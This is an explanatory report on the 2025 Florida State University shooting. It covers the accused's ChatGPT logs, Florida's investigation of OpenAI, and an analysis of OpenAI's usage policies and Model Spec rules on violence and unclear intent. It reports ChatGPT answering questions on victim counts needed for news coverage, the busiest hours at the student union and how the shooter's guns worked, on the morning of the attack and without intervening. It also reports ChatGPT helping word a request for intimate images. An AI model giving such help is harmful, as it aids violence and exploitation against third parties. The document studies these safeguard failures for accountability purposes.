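# ChatGPT's safeguards against violence planning and the Florida State University shooting

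## The shooting, the chat records and the Florida investigation

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded several other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old student there. He has pleaded not guilty, according to JBizNews' *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged ChatGPT Role in Florida State University Mass Shooting*, and has not yet been tried. On the morning of the attack, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, answered his questions about how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how many victims it takes to reach the national news, when the student union is busiest and how to work two kinds of gun.

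A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over those answers. The company replied that ChatGPT had given facts anyone could find online. The case also raises practical questions about why ChatGPT answered and what would have had to be different for the model, or anyone at OpenAI, to detect that the user might be planning an attack.

### The attack

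Most of the exact times come from the grand jury that indicted the accused in May 2025 and published its findings alongside the charges. *Hero Cop, Jammed Gun Saved Lives During FSU Shooting, Indictment Reveals* (Caputo, 2025) gives them to the second. At 11:57 a.m. the gunman parked beside the student union, the busiest building on campus. A witness saw him take a shotgun from the car and aim it at a man nearby. It did not fire, and he put it back, took a handgun and began shooting within half a minute. He shot people on the lawn, ran through the union and killed Tiru Chabba, 45, outside its western entrance. After shooting two more people near the bookstore, he went back inside and killed Robert Morales, 57, in the food court. At 12:00:27, three minutes and three seconds after the first shot, a campus police officer, Cody Poppell, shot him in the jaw.

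The two people killed were Morales, who ran the university's dining services, and Chabba, a regional manager for a food company that supplied it. Both guns came from the home of the accused's parents, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons*, and the handgun belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The grand jury concluded that he had acted alone and picked his victims at random.

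It also concluded that there was no early warning. WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025) reports that this finding rested on records from his schools, his previous college and FSU, which showed no threats and no history of mental illness. Investigators have traditionally looked for warnings in such records. Press accounts of the findings don't mention chat records.

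NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* reports five people injured in the shooting, while Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*, reports six wounded. The difference is mostly one of definition. In the City of Tallahassee's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), issued on the day of the shooting, the police chief counted two dead, five others hit by gunfire and one more person hurt while running away. The hospital's figure adds to the confusion, because it took in six patients and, as CBS News reported, officials counted the alleged gunman among those in hospital. The best reading is that five people were wounded by gunfire and six were injured in all.

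The charges do not settle how many people were wounded. The indictment has two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and seven is more than either figure for the wounded. Attempted murder does not require that a bullet hit anyone, and the grand jury described the gunman firing at people as they fled. Caputo guesses that the seven counts include two for people without critical injuries.

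Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The trial has been postponed several times, and WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026) reports that it is now set for 8 June 2027. State Attorney Jack Campbell, the local prosecutor, said the defence still had much to work through, including questions about the accused's mental state.

### How the messages became public

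The chat records became public through the prosecution's file. On 31 July 2025 prosecutors gave the defence a list of their evidence, which included more than 270 photographs and ChatGPT conversations from OpenAI, according to WCTV's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. WCTV, a Tallahassee television station, obtained the logs from the state attorney's office and was the first to report on them, just as lawyers for Morales's family announced that they meant to sue OpenAI. Other newsrooms followed, including the Orlando station WKMG, which got its copy through a public records request, according to its *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

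Campbell would not discuss the messages themselves. In WTXL's *ChatGPT records give insight into mind of alleged gunman*, he said his office obtains such material with warrants and subpoenas, and compared it to reading a suspect's diary.

The full record is far larger than the few lines that news reports repeat. The Florida Phoenix, in a story that Orlando Weekly carried, counted more than 13,000 messages between the accused and ChatGPT, the earliest from March 2024. News4JAX (2026) gives the same total and attributes it to the state attorney's office. That averages a little over thirty messages a day for roughly thirteen months, counting both sides of the conversation. NPR reported that court filings put only about 200 of them into evidence. Read together, the selected messages show a clear progression toward the attack, but a system assessing them as they arrived would have received them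 scattered among thousands of others.

Most of the other chats were about ordinary student life. The accused asked for help with homework, exercise and losing weight. He uploaded pictures of himself and asked what to wear and whether he looked fat. He had ChatGPT draft messages to women he liked, and complained that women found him ugly. WKMG also found long stretches about history, Christianity and video games.

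Suicide came up repeatedly from late March 2024 onwards. Some of his questions were personal, and others were about procedure, such as how the police investigate a suicide or how FSU handles one. ChatGPT sometimes expressed concern for him and sometimes gave the kind of information a web search returns. It told him that it could not diagnose him and suggested a counsellor. WCTV found at least one message that gave him the number of the national suicide line. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, puts the number of such referrals at two in her federal lawsuit. Her *Complaint* (2026) quotes the logs at length, but does so to support her case.

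He also repeatedly asked about political violence. At least three times he brought up Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people when he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nearly a year before the shooting, he asked, "What if Timothy McVeigh was right?" In March 2025 he asked what counts as terrorism, then whether the attackers at Columbine High School in 1999 and Virginia Tech in 2007 were terrorists. He had been asking about violence for most of a year, though a student of history or politics might have asked the same questions. Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*, citing WCTV, reports that the conversations did not turn towards violence until days before the attack, which is accurate only if "violence" means a shooting of his own.

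In a chat on a different subject in September 2024, the accused told ChatGPT that he was talking online to a 15-year-old girl and asked whether this was legal. ChatGPT told him it was not. In March 2025 he asked how to get intimate pictures from a "long-distance girlfriend", without giving her age, and ChatGPT helped him word the request. The Phoenix could not tell whether ChatGPT had lost the earlier information or had treated the girlfriend as a different person.

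### The last morning

The night before the shooting, the accused told ChatGPT that God had given up on him. The next morning he asked what the point of life was "when everybody sees you as a bug", and ChatGPT tried to console him. According to WKMG, his next question was "If there was a shooting at FSU, how would the country react?"

ChatGPT answered within two seconds, describing a campus lockdown, a rush of national media and condolences from the president. The longer text in Joshi's complaint also mentions vigils, protests, renewed debate over gun laws and press interest in the attacker's background. The answer reads like a competent summary of how such events usually go. The passages that the press and the complaint reproduce include no question about why he wanted to know.

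He then asked when the last school shooting had been. ChatGPT told him it had happened two days earlier and suggested that the press had paid little attention because nobody had died. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it usually takes to get into the media. ChatGPT gave an unofficial threshold and listed circumstances that make coverage more likely. About a minute later he wrote, "what about 3 plus at fsu". ChatGPT replied that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage".

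In this exchange, the accused came closer to stating a plan than in any other that reporters have published. He mentioned how many victims there might be and a location, his own university, but framed the message as a question about the news.

Over the next two hours he asked how to operate a shotgun and a Glock handgun, how their safety mechanisms work, and whether the shotgun could take a certain kind of ammunition. At one point ChatGPT asked, "Want to tell me more about what you're planning on using it for?" as part of an offer to recommend a suitable gun or ammunition.

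Between questions about guns, he asked what had happened to other mass shooters, whether most school shooters are convicted and whether Florida has maximum security prisons. He also asked when the FSU student union is busiest. ChatGPT replied that it was busiest at weekday lunchtimes, between 11:30 and 1:30, and the attack took place within those hours.

News reports disagree about his last question to ChatGPT. WKMG and WTXL say it was about the student union, while WCTV and the Phoenix say it was about the shotgun's safety catch. The second account is better because the Phoenix gives a time for the question, 11:54. According to the City of Tallahassee's police timeline, he reached a campus parking garage at about 11:00, spent most of an hour getting in and out of the car, and left at 11:51. He therefore sent the message about three minutes before the first shots, between leaving the garage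 and parking beside the union. ChatGPT explained the safety catch and offered to adjust the answer if he had a different model of shotgun.

The shotgun then failed, and the gunman did all his shooting with the handgun. The most notorious answer in the record was therefore about a weapon that wounded nobody, which may matter to a court deciding what caused the deaths. The shotgun's failure does little to explain why ChatGPT answered, since nobody could have known at 11:54 that the shotgun would jam.

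WKMG called the replies to all these questions "detailed and technical". WCTV found no sign in the logs that ChatGPT had confronted him about his suicidal thoughts, the questions about campus or the guns.

### The attorney general's two announcements

On 9 April 2026, within days of the first reports, Uthmeier announced in a social media video that his office was investigating OpenAI. WPTV quotes him as saying that subpoenas were "forthcoming". Besides the shooting, he spoke of child sexual abuse material, the encouragement of suicide and threats to national security. His office declined to say whether the investigation was civil or criminal, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026). NPR later described it as civil.

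The second announcement, on 21 April, was narrower and much more serious. At a press conference in Tampa, Uthmeier said that prosecutors had initially reviewed the chat logs and that the state's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation. Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) quotes him as saying that ChatGPT had given the gunman "significant advice". His office's press release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), quotes him as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". The legal basis is a Florida rule that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a party to it.

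In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Florida attorney general alleges ChatGPT advised FSU campus shooter* (2026), Uthmeier says ChatGPT advised the shooter on the type of gun, matching ammunition, whether a gun would be useful at short range, and the time of day and place on campus where he would meet the most people. Much of this matches the published logs. The claim about the place goes further than the exchange that reporters quoted, in which the accused named the student union himself and asked only about the time, which ChatGPT supplied. Prosecutors have the whole record and may have seen other messages.

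The subpoenas demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on three subjects: users who threaten to harm others, users who threaten to harm themselves, and cooperation with the police, including the reporting of "possible past, present, or future crime". They covered the period from 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026, and OpenAI had to date every change to the policies and materials. The accused's messages begin in March 2024. The state also demanded organisation charts for three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the attack.

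The published requests concern people and paperwork, and do not cover how OpenAI trained the model to handle questions about weapons, what tests it ran, or what its automated systems recorded about this account. This focus fits the theory Uthmeier set out in Tampa, where he said that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". According to NPR, he conceded that this was uncharted territory and that he did not know whether OpenAI was criminally liable.

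The Florida Attorney General's Office filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and said the criminal investigation was continuing. On 8 September, Rohrer (2026) still described an investigation as under way in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*. Later that month, the state made a further filing in the civil case, which WFSU covered in *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026).

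### OpenAI's reply, and when it told the police

OpenAI responded through a spokesperson, Kate Waters, on the day of the second announcement. She called the shooting a tragedy but said ChatGPT was not responsible for it. She said that its answers were factual and contained only information already widely available online, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The fuller text in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* adds that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day for legitimate purposes, and that the company keeps working to detect harmful intent.

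Uthmeier and OpenAI address different points. Uthmeier objects that the answers were useful to a killer, which can be true even of facts from a public website. OpenAI's defence concerns where the information came from and the tone in which ChatGPT delivered it. The published logs of the last morning mostly support the company on tone. The answers are flat and informative, and none of those quoted urges the user to do anything. Joshi's complaint argues instead that months of friendly, flattering conversation emboldened him. Neither Uthmeier's nor OpenAI's April statement dealt with what the questions indicated together, given that the same person asked them on the same morning.

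OpenAI also said in a statement to WCTV and the Phoenix that "after learning of the incident in late April 2025" it had identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect and had "proactively shared this information with law enforcement". The statement places both steps after the attack but gives no exact date for either. The Phoenix asked when OpenAI had contacted the police and how its reporting system worked, but got no answer. ChatGPT conversations were on the prosecution's evidence list by the end of July 2025, which suggests that OpenAI contacted the police within about three months, although investigators could also have taken the chats from the accused's own devices. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it knew of the danger before the attack.

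### How a chat model answers, and where the safeguards sit

The comparison with a person misdescribes ChatGPT. A chat model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Further training on sample conversations and ratings of its answers makes it behave like a helpful assistant and refuse some requests. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model its context, which consists of that message, the earlier part of the conversation and, in some cases, stored notes from other conversations. The model then builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time. Normally, no employee sees the question before the answer goes out.

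A model produces a refusal by the same process as any other answer, so whether it refuses a request depends on its training and on what is in the context. The accused's chat record contains at least one refusal. The Phoenix reported that, days before the attack, ChatGPT broke off a sexual role-play when his requests became more extreme. In that case the content itself was the problem, whereas a question about a safety catch looks the same whether it comes from a new gun owner or from someone on his way to commit murder.

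The model's own behaviour is one of three safeguards. The second is scanning, in which separate programs called classifiers score conversations for signs of misuse and can flag an account for OpenAI to review and possibly close. The third is referral, in which OpenAI reports a user to the police. Each can work or fail without the others. For example, the model may refuse a request that nobody ever reviews, or answer one that a classifier flags a moment later.

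In a Canadian case, police allege that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI's scanning systems had detected her account about eight months earlier, and the company had banned it but had not told the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). NPR, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that staff had been worried enough to consider alerting the police, but the company decided against it.

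The model answered the FSU account's messages, and the referral came after two men had died. Less is known about the scanning than about these other steps. OpenAI's April 2026 statements mention no flag before the attack, and Joshi's complaint alleges that ChatGPT never passed the conversation to a human reviewer, even on the morning of the attack.

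## What OpenAI's rules say about violence and weapons

Whether ChatGPT malfunctioned when it answered the accused's questions depends on what OpenAI meant it to do. The company publishes its rules in two documents. The usage policies set out what people may not use OpenAI's services for, and the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers only the model, while the product also includes features such as memory, monitoring and enforcement of the policies.

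A user can therefore break the usage policies while the model follows the Model Spec. Someone planning a robbery who asks ChatGPT when a bank closes is using it for a crime, which the policies forbid. The model still follows the Spec if it answers, because the question is ordinary and the user has not said why he is asking.

### Three versions of the usage policies

On 29 January 2025, OpenAI amended its usage policies for the last time before the shooting. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes that amendment as clarifying "prohibitions under applicable laws" and mentions no change on violence or weapons. The rule in force on the day of the attack was therefore almost certainly the one written in January 2024. Under that rule, which The Independent quoted when it was new, users were not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and one example of such harm was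 to "develop or use weapons". Army Technology quoted a spokesperson who also mentioned injuring others and destroying property.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a single list for all its products. The list, in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), includes "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence" and "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives). Threats and intimidation are a separate item.

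The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 has the same wording on violence and weapons, the two items most relevant to Florida's criminal investigation. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes to the rules on training rival models, protections for children and teenagers, high-stakes decisions, national security work and companies that resell access. OpenAI announced these changes in October, six months after Florida opened its investigation.

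The important change came in October 2025, when OpenAI added "procurement" to its weapons rule and expressly included conventional weapons. It also made the rule a separate prohibition. Previously, the policy had listed developing or using weapons as an example of harming someone.

### What the weapons clause means for gun owners

A shotgun is a conventional weapon, and a question about its safety catch concerns its use. Read literally, the current clause would bar a deer hunter from asking which ammunition fits his rifle, or a widow from asking how to unload her late husband's pistol. The older wording would not have barred either question, because neither person is trying to harm anyone.

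OpenAI probably does not intend the literal reading. The list appears under the words "Protect people", and OpenAI introduces it with everyone's right to safety and security. The terms "development" and "procurement" suit people who make and buy arms, and the clause's history also has little to do with hunters. According to Army Technology, an earlier version banned both weapons development and military uses. OpenAI dropped the military ban in January 2024, and its spokesperson said the company wanted room for national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

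The most sensible reading is that the clause forbids using ChatGPT to make, obtain or use weapons in order to hurt people. OpenAI could easily have written that. As the clause stands, a careful gun owner could reasonably conclude that he breaks the rules whenever he asks ChatGPT about his own rifle.

On the sensible reading of the policies, whether a question is allowed depends on the user's purpose, so the same question can be allowed from one person and forbidden from another. If prosecutors are right about why the accused was asking, even his question about lunchtime at the student union broke the policies. Such a rule helps in deciding whether to close an account once somebody knows the user's purpose, but it gives little guidance to a model that has to answer within seconds.

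OpenAI's current policies also say, "We assume the very best of our users." OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes the same assumption but adds that the company takes action, which can include ending a user's access, when it detects an attempt to plan or carry out violence.

### The Model Spec of April 2025

On 11 April, six days before the shooting, OpenAI (2025) published the Model Spec that was current when it happened. Most of the text is instructions to the model. OpenAI adds commentary for human readers and short sample conversations, with some answers marked as compliant and others as violations.

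OpenAI's platform rules rank above all other instructions, and neither users nor companies that build on its models can override them. Users can change lower-ranked defaults, such as tone. The rules on good intentions, dangerous information, illegal activity and imminent harm are all platform rules.

The April text followed a major revision two months earlier. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed itself to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails to reduce the risk of real harm. In the Spec, OpenAI calls harmful instructions "particularly challenging" because empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm. One of its examples is advice that helps a user carry out a violent act.

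#### Good intentions

Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the model never to refuse a request unless one of its rules requires it. When an ambiguous request has both acceptable and unacceptable reasonable readings, the model should assume the user means well and not judge them. For example, if a user types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders may lawfully trade shares, and refusing would violate the rules.

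The rule doesn't account for how serious the harm could be if the user had bad intentions. Unless another rule applies, a question that might come from a murderer gets the same benefit of the doubt as one that might come from a tax cheat. This is a weakness in the drafting, although the other rules partly make up for it.

#### Dangerous information

Under one of those rules, the model should not give anyone "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that are illegal or could hurt people. In OpenAI's example, the model may describe methamphetamine, its chemical components and its dangers, but it must not supply a recipe with quantities, temperatures or timings, even for a historical or educational purpose.

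Much of the information people ask for is dual-use, meaning it has both ordinary and harmful uses. The model should answer such questions with neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and "strategic insights that could amplify the risk of harm". For instance, it may confirm that the Ebola virus is on the American government's list of closely regulated pathogens, but it must not explain how to grow a tiny sample of a dangerous agent into a useful quantity.

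OpenAI does not define a strategic insight, and its examples come from chemistry, biology and explosives. The rule is fairly easy to apply to a recipe, because the model can leave out the quantities. A fact about crowds or news coverage has no quantities, so the model would have to judge whether the fact itself adds to the danger. The text also has no specific rule about firearms. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its bomb examples extend the rule to explosives. OpenAI notes that the public version may omit some details, so the company may have had more specific internal guidance on guns.

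#### Illegal activity

Under OpenAI's rules, if a user indicates that they intend to do something illegal, the model should refuse to help, "even if it would have provided the same information in a different context". OpenAI explains that helping would amount to endorsing the act.

Two sample questions illustrate this. In one, the user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume so that he can buy enough explosives. In the other, the user asks only for the volume of a spherical bomb of that size. The model should refuse the first user and answer the second, even though the calculation is the same.

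OpenAI also counts an answer to the first user as a violation if it declines to help with a bomb but then gives him the volume of an ordinary sphere. Refusing doesn't keep the formula secret, since any school textbook has it. The answer changes because the user said he wants to build a bomb.

This weakens OpenAI's main public defence in the Florida case, that the answers contained only widely available facts. That defence helps to show that the answers were not dangerous information, but it does not address the rule on illegal activity. Under that rule, the model should refuse even textbook geometry once the user has revealed a harmful purpose. The harder question for OpenAI under its own rules is whether the accused had revealed such a purpose.

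The section on extremism also calls for a different answer when a user states an interest in joining a group. A user who asks about the Islamic State group should get a factual account, but one who says he has been considering joining should get a warning about the group's crimes and the legal consequences, and a suggestion that he talk to someone he trusts. A neutral description of how people usually join would violate the rules in his case, though it might be appropriate for someone studying terrorism.

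In the sample closest to the FSU case, the user writes only "I want to shoot someone." This is not a request, so the model has nothing to refuse. It should suggest that the user talk to someone they trust or find professional support. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as having "minor issues" and offering advice on getting a gun as a violation.

OpenAI does not show how the model should respond if the same user then asks how a safety catch works. The rule implies that it should refuse, since he has already indicated what he wants to do. But each sample about weapons has only one message and one reply, so none shows a user's stated wish changing the answer to a later, ordinary question.

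#### Imminent harm

The model should also "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" when it identifies a dangerous situation. None of the examples shows a user who may be about to hurt somebody else, although this sounds like the rule best suited to a planned attack. The examples include a gas leak in a kitchen, unsteady scaffolding above a worker, a pan left on a lit stove and a stranger outside a frightened user's home. In each, the user is the person at risk or has had a domestic accident.

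In OpenAI's closest example to a question about a gun, a user on a video call asks how to use a chainsaw. The model should assume that the user is a beginner and recommend professional guidance. OpenAI thus treats a dangerous tool as a hazard to the person using it.

The model should also hold back until the danger is clear. It should say nothing when a cook walks away from a lit stove, but speak up once black smoke rises from the pan. In the sample about the stranger, the model should tell the user to call the emergency services. OpenAI labels a reply "overstepping" if the model announces that it is calling the police itself. Referring cases to the police was therefore a job for the company's staff and systems.

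### What the model should do when intent is unclear

Together, these rules form a rough procedure. The model should leave forbidden detail out of its answers for everybody. If the user has indicated an illegal purpose, it should also refuse help that it would give to someone else. Otherwise, it should normally answer. In the rule on illegal activity, OpenAI says the model should typically assume the best and comply when the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids it.

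The model should therefore assume good faith until a user indicates a harmful purpose, after which preventing harm takes priority. If platform rules conflict, OpenAI says the model should "default to inaction". This fallback seldom applies here, because OpenAI wrote the rule on good intentions to apply only where its safety limits do not.

Much then depends on what counts as indicating a purpose. In OpenAI's samples, users say outright that they want help building a bomb or have been thinking of joining a terrorist group. No sample requires the model to infer a purpose from several questions that are each harmless alone. Other parts of the April text support a broader reading. The model should consider context, including the user's history where available, and if it cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier conversation as still relevant.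 But these passages are mainly about following instructions properly, and OpenAI does not connect them to detecting danger. The narrower reading fits the text better, because the instruction to comply in unclear cases is part of the rule on illegal activity itself.

OpenAI says the model should "never" ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the second bomb example, asking whether the user really means to build a bomb is a violation, just as refusing is. OpenAI gives no reason, but one likely reason is that a person with a violent plan would lie, while honest users would feel accused. The ban still has a real drawback, because a question can make someone pause, and an evasive or alarming reply would give the model new evidence. The model may ask about a user's aims for other reasons, such as giving better advice, as ChatGPT did when it offered to recommend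 a suitable gun or ammunition to the accused.

### Misuse as the user's fault

OpenAI accepts that people will exploit this good faith, and gives shoplifting as an example. The model should refuse to give tips on getting away with theft. But if someone who runs a small shop asks which methods to look out for, it should describe them, although a thief could learn from the same list. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" but considers it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could have a harmful use. It regards this as "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". Its usage policies cover such misuse, and OpenAI may act against the user's account.

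The reasoning is sound, within limits. If the thief and the shopkeeper send the same message, no rule about answers can help one and stop the other. Refusing both would fail many honest people to inconvenience a few thieves, who could find the list elsewhere. OpenAI makes a similar point about spam and scams, which are hard for a model to prevent because the harm comes from how people use the text.

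But this reasoning holds only while the model has no evidence about the person asking. Once a conversation contains such evidence, the model has a basis for telling the thief from the shopkeeper, and OpenAI's own bomb examples treat answering the wrong person as the model's mistake. The division of labour also assumes that enforcement can wait. Closing an account a week later may be good enough for a shoplifter, but it is far too late for a user who means to kill people that afternoon.

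### What later versions changed

OpenAI (2025) issued another version of the Spec on 27 October 2025, six months after the shooting. It opens with "red-line principles". The first says that OpenAI's models should never help anyone commit severe harms such as acts of violence. Its examples, which include genocide, war crimes and torture, are on the scale of states and armies. A shooting by one person is also an act of violence, but the principle doesn't explain how a model could recognise one in advance.

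OpenAI also changed how the model should decline. In the April text, the model flatly refuses a user who wants the steps for building a remotely detonated bomb. In the October text, it still withholds the instructions but offers to explain in general terms how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. This is a safe completion, an answer that leaves out the unsafe part of a request and helps with the rest. OpenAI kept flat refusals for clear malice. A user who asks for the volume of a bomb but shows no sign of wanting to build one still gets the figure, now with a safety note.

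The rule on illegal activity hardly changed. The model should still refuse an ordinary question only if the user indicates an illegal purpose. In unclear cases it should still assume the best, and it still may not ask what the user intends. OpenAI expanded the passage on good intentions. The model should now assume, "unless given evidence to the contrary", that users lean towards kindness and the general good of humanity. That phrase allows the model to suspect a user, but OpenAI does not explain how much evidence it needs.

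The rule on self-harm changed far more. By October 2025 it covered cases where the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, even if the user has not mentioned suicide. In the new example, a user writes that he has lost his job and cannot pay his rent, then asks where to buy a rope. Normally the model would simply tell him that hardware shops sell it. Here it should express concern and direct him to a crisis line, and OpenAI marks an answer that names a shop as a violation.

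The FSU case seems to call for this kind of inference, in which an ordinary question becomes alarming because of its context. OpenAI included an example of it in the rule on danger to the user but gave no equivalent example for danger to other people. One argument for the difference is that a mistaken message of concern does little damage to someone who wants rope for a boat, while treating an innocent gun owner as a possible murderer is insulting. But this mainly supports a gentler reply when it is unclear whether the user plans violence, and does not explain why the model should draw no inference at all.

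The next two updates covered other subjects. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which would not have applied to a 20-year-old. An August 2026 update covered teenagers again, as well as questions based on false premises and honesty about what a model can do, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

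On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including minimising harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm means keeping to firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should shape the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

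That subsection could matter a great deal for violence, since it asks the model to work out a user's intention from more than the latest message, though its practical effect may be smaller. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and summarised the new pages as advice to adapt to a user's history without reading too much into it or revealing private information, which mostly concerns personal service. He found the red lines unchanged and the document as a whole similar in philosophy and practice. He criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. He also complained that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what the highest-ranking rules are for.

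### A target that the models do not always meet

Nobody can tell from the Spec alone how ChatGPT would behave on a given day. OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 text, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and repeated the sentence in October 2025. A year later it said the same of the reorganised version and added that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

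In March 2026, OpenAI gave four reasons why its models may not follow its written rules. Training can lag behind changes to the rules. It can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts them. It cannot cover every situation that comes up among so many users. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave wrongly in new situations. OpenAI also said that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use", and that some of its rules exist to make up for this.

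Outside researchers have also noted the gap. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models follow their developers' published rules, gives an example from the month of the shooting, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to the Spec. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different kinds of feedback in training. The example concerns flattery and proves nothing about violence, but it shows that ordinary training pushed a model away from a written rule. OpenAI's own tests show newer models following the Spec better, although OpenAI concedes that a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent rules.

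The version of the Spec published on 11 April may have had little or no influence on the model that answered the accused on 17 April. OpenAI tells each model to follow the version it was trained on and to ignore later ones, and it aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do. The 11 April version is good evidence of how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave that week, but much weaker evidence of what the model had learned.

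## When a factual answer becomes help with planning

Uthmeier calls ChatGPT's answers advice to a killer, while OpenAI calls them facts. The same answer can be both. A railway timetable, for example, is factual and also helps someone who plans to rob the train. Judging ChatGPT's answers requires defining planning help and then examining each answer separately, because they differ a good deal.

### Information, help, encouragement and failure to intervene

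An answer is plain information if it would be much the same, and about as useful, whoever asked. It becomes planning help when it advances a particular plan by settling something the planner still had to work out or by correcting a mistake. Similarly, under the rule on illegal activity in OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec, the model should refuse to provide guidance, instructions, actionable steps or "improvements to user-provided plans".

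Encouragement influences a person's willingness to commit violence, through praise, urging or agreement that violence is justified. Failure to intervene means that nobody asks what is wrong, ends the conversation or alerts anyone.

OpenAI's opponents make all of these charges, often together. Florida's civil *Complaint* alleges both help and encouragement, saying that ChatGPT "proactively aids, abets, and promotes dangerous activities". Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the attack, sued in July 2026. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Mall, 2026) also alleges help, but much of it lists things ChatGPT failed to do, from calming the user down to reporting him. A court or a reader could accept that whole list and still conclude that the answers gave him no real help.

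Helping with an attack is also different from being at fault for it. A shop that sells a burglar a ladder has helped him get in, but people wouldn't blame the shop unless the clerk had reason to suspect him. How much an answer helped depends on whether it added anything a web search would not, and on how specific it was to a place, time or weapon. It also matters whether the answer encouraged the act. Fault depends mostly on whether the user's purpose was apparent when ChatGPT answered.

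### The questions of the last morning

The table applies these four tests to the main questions. The last column gives what OpenAI's published rules asked of the model.

| Subject of the question | Innocent reading | Harmful reading | The answer against the four tests | What the rules asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | A student is worried about one | He wants to know what his own attack would achieve | Added little; named the campus but stayed general; no encouragement; purpose unclear | Answer neutrally, and respond with support to the despair he had just expressed |
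| How many victims bring news coverage, then "3 plus at fsu" | He is curious about why the press ignores some shootings | He is deciding how many people to shoot | Added a ready-made guideline; applied it to his campus; no urging, but described a reward; purpose nearer the surface than anywhere else | Leave out strategic insights; refuse if he had indicated a plan |
| When the student union is busiest | He wants to avoid the queues or meet people | He wants the largest number of victims | Added almost nothing for an FSU student; exact about place and time; no encouragement; purpose invisible in the question alone | Answer, unless earlier messages had indicated a plan |
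| How a shotgun and a Glock work | He is a new owner, or wants to avoid an accident | He is preparing his weapons | Added little to a manual; specific to his guns; no urging in the published answers; purpose invisible in the question alone | Give facts and safety advice, unless earlier messages had indicated a plan |
| The last question, about the shotgun's safety catch | He is at a shooting range with an unfamiliar gun | He is about to fire at people | Saved him a short search; specific to his gun; no encouragement; purpose invisible in the question alone | The same as for the other gun questions |

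The answers about news coverage do worst. In the first, which Mall quotes at length, ChatGPT gave the user a rule of thumb and a list of exceptions. With a web search, he would have had to work out a rule himself from articles and studies.

One item on the list was the age of the victims, which the accused had not asked about. An NBC editor wrote that ChatGPT had "advised" the accused on this. In *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, Brown (2026), who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the word implies a recommendation, when ChatGPT seems only to have given neutral information. Brown is right about the word, because the item is part of a description of how the news media behave. But even a neutral list of what makes a killing more newsworthy is useful to a person who wants to kill for attention.

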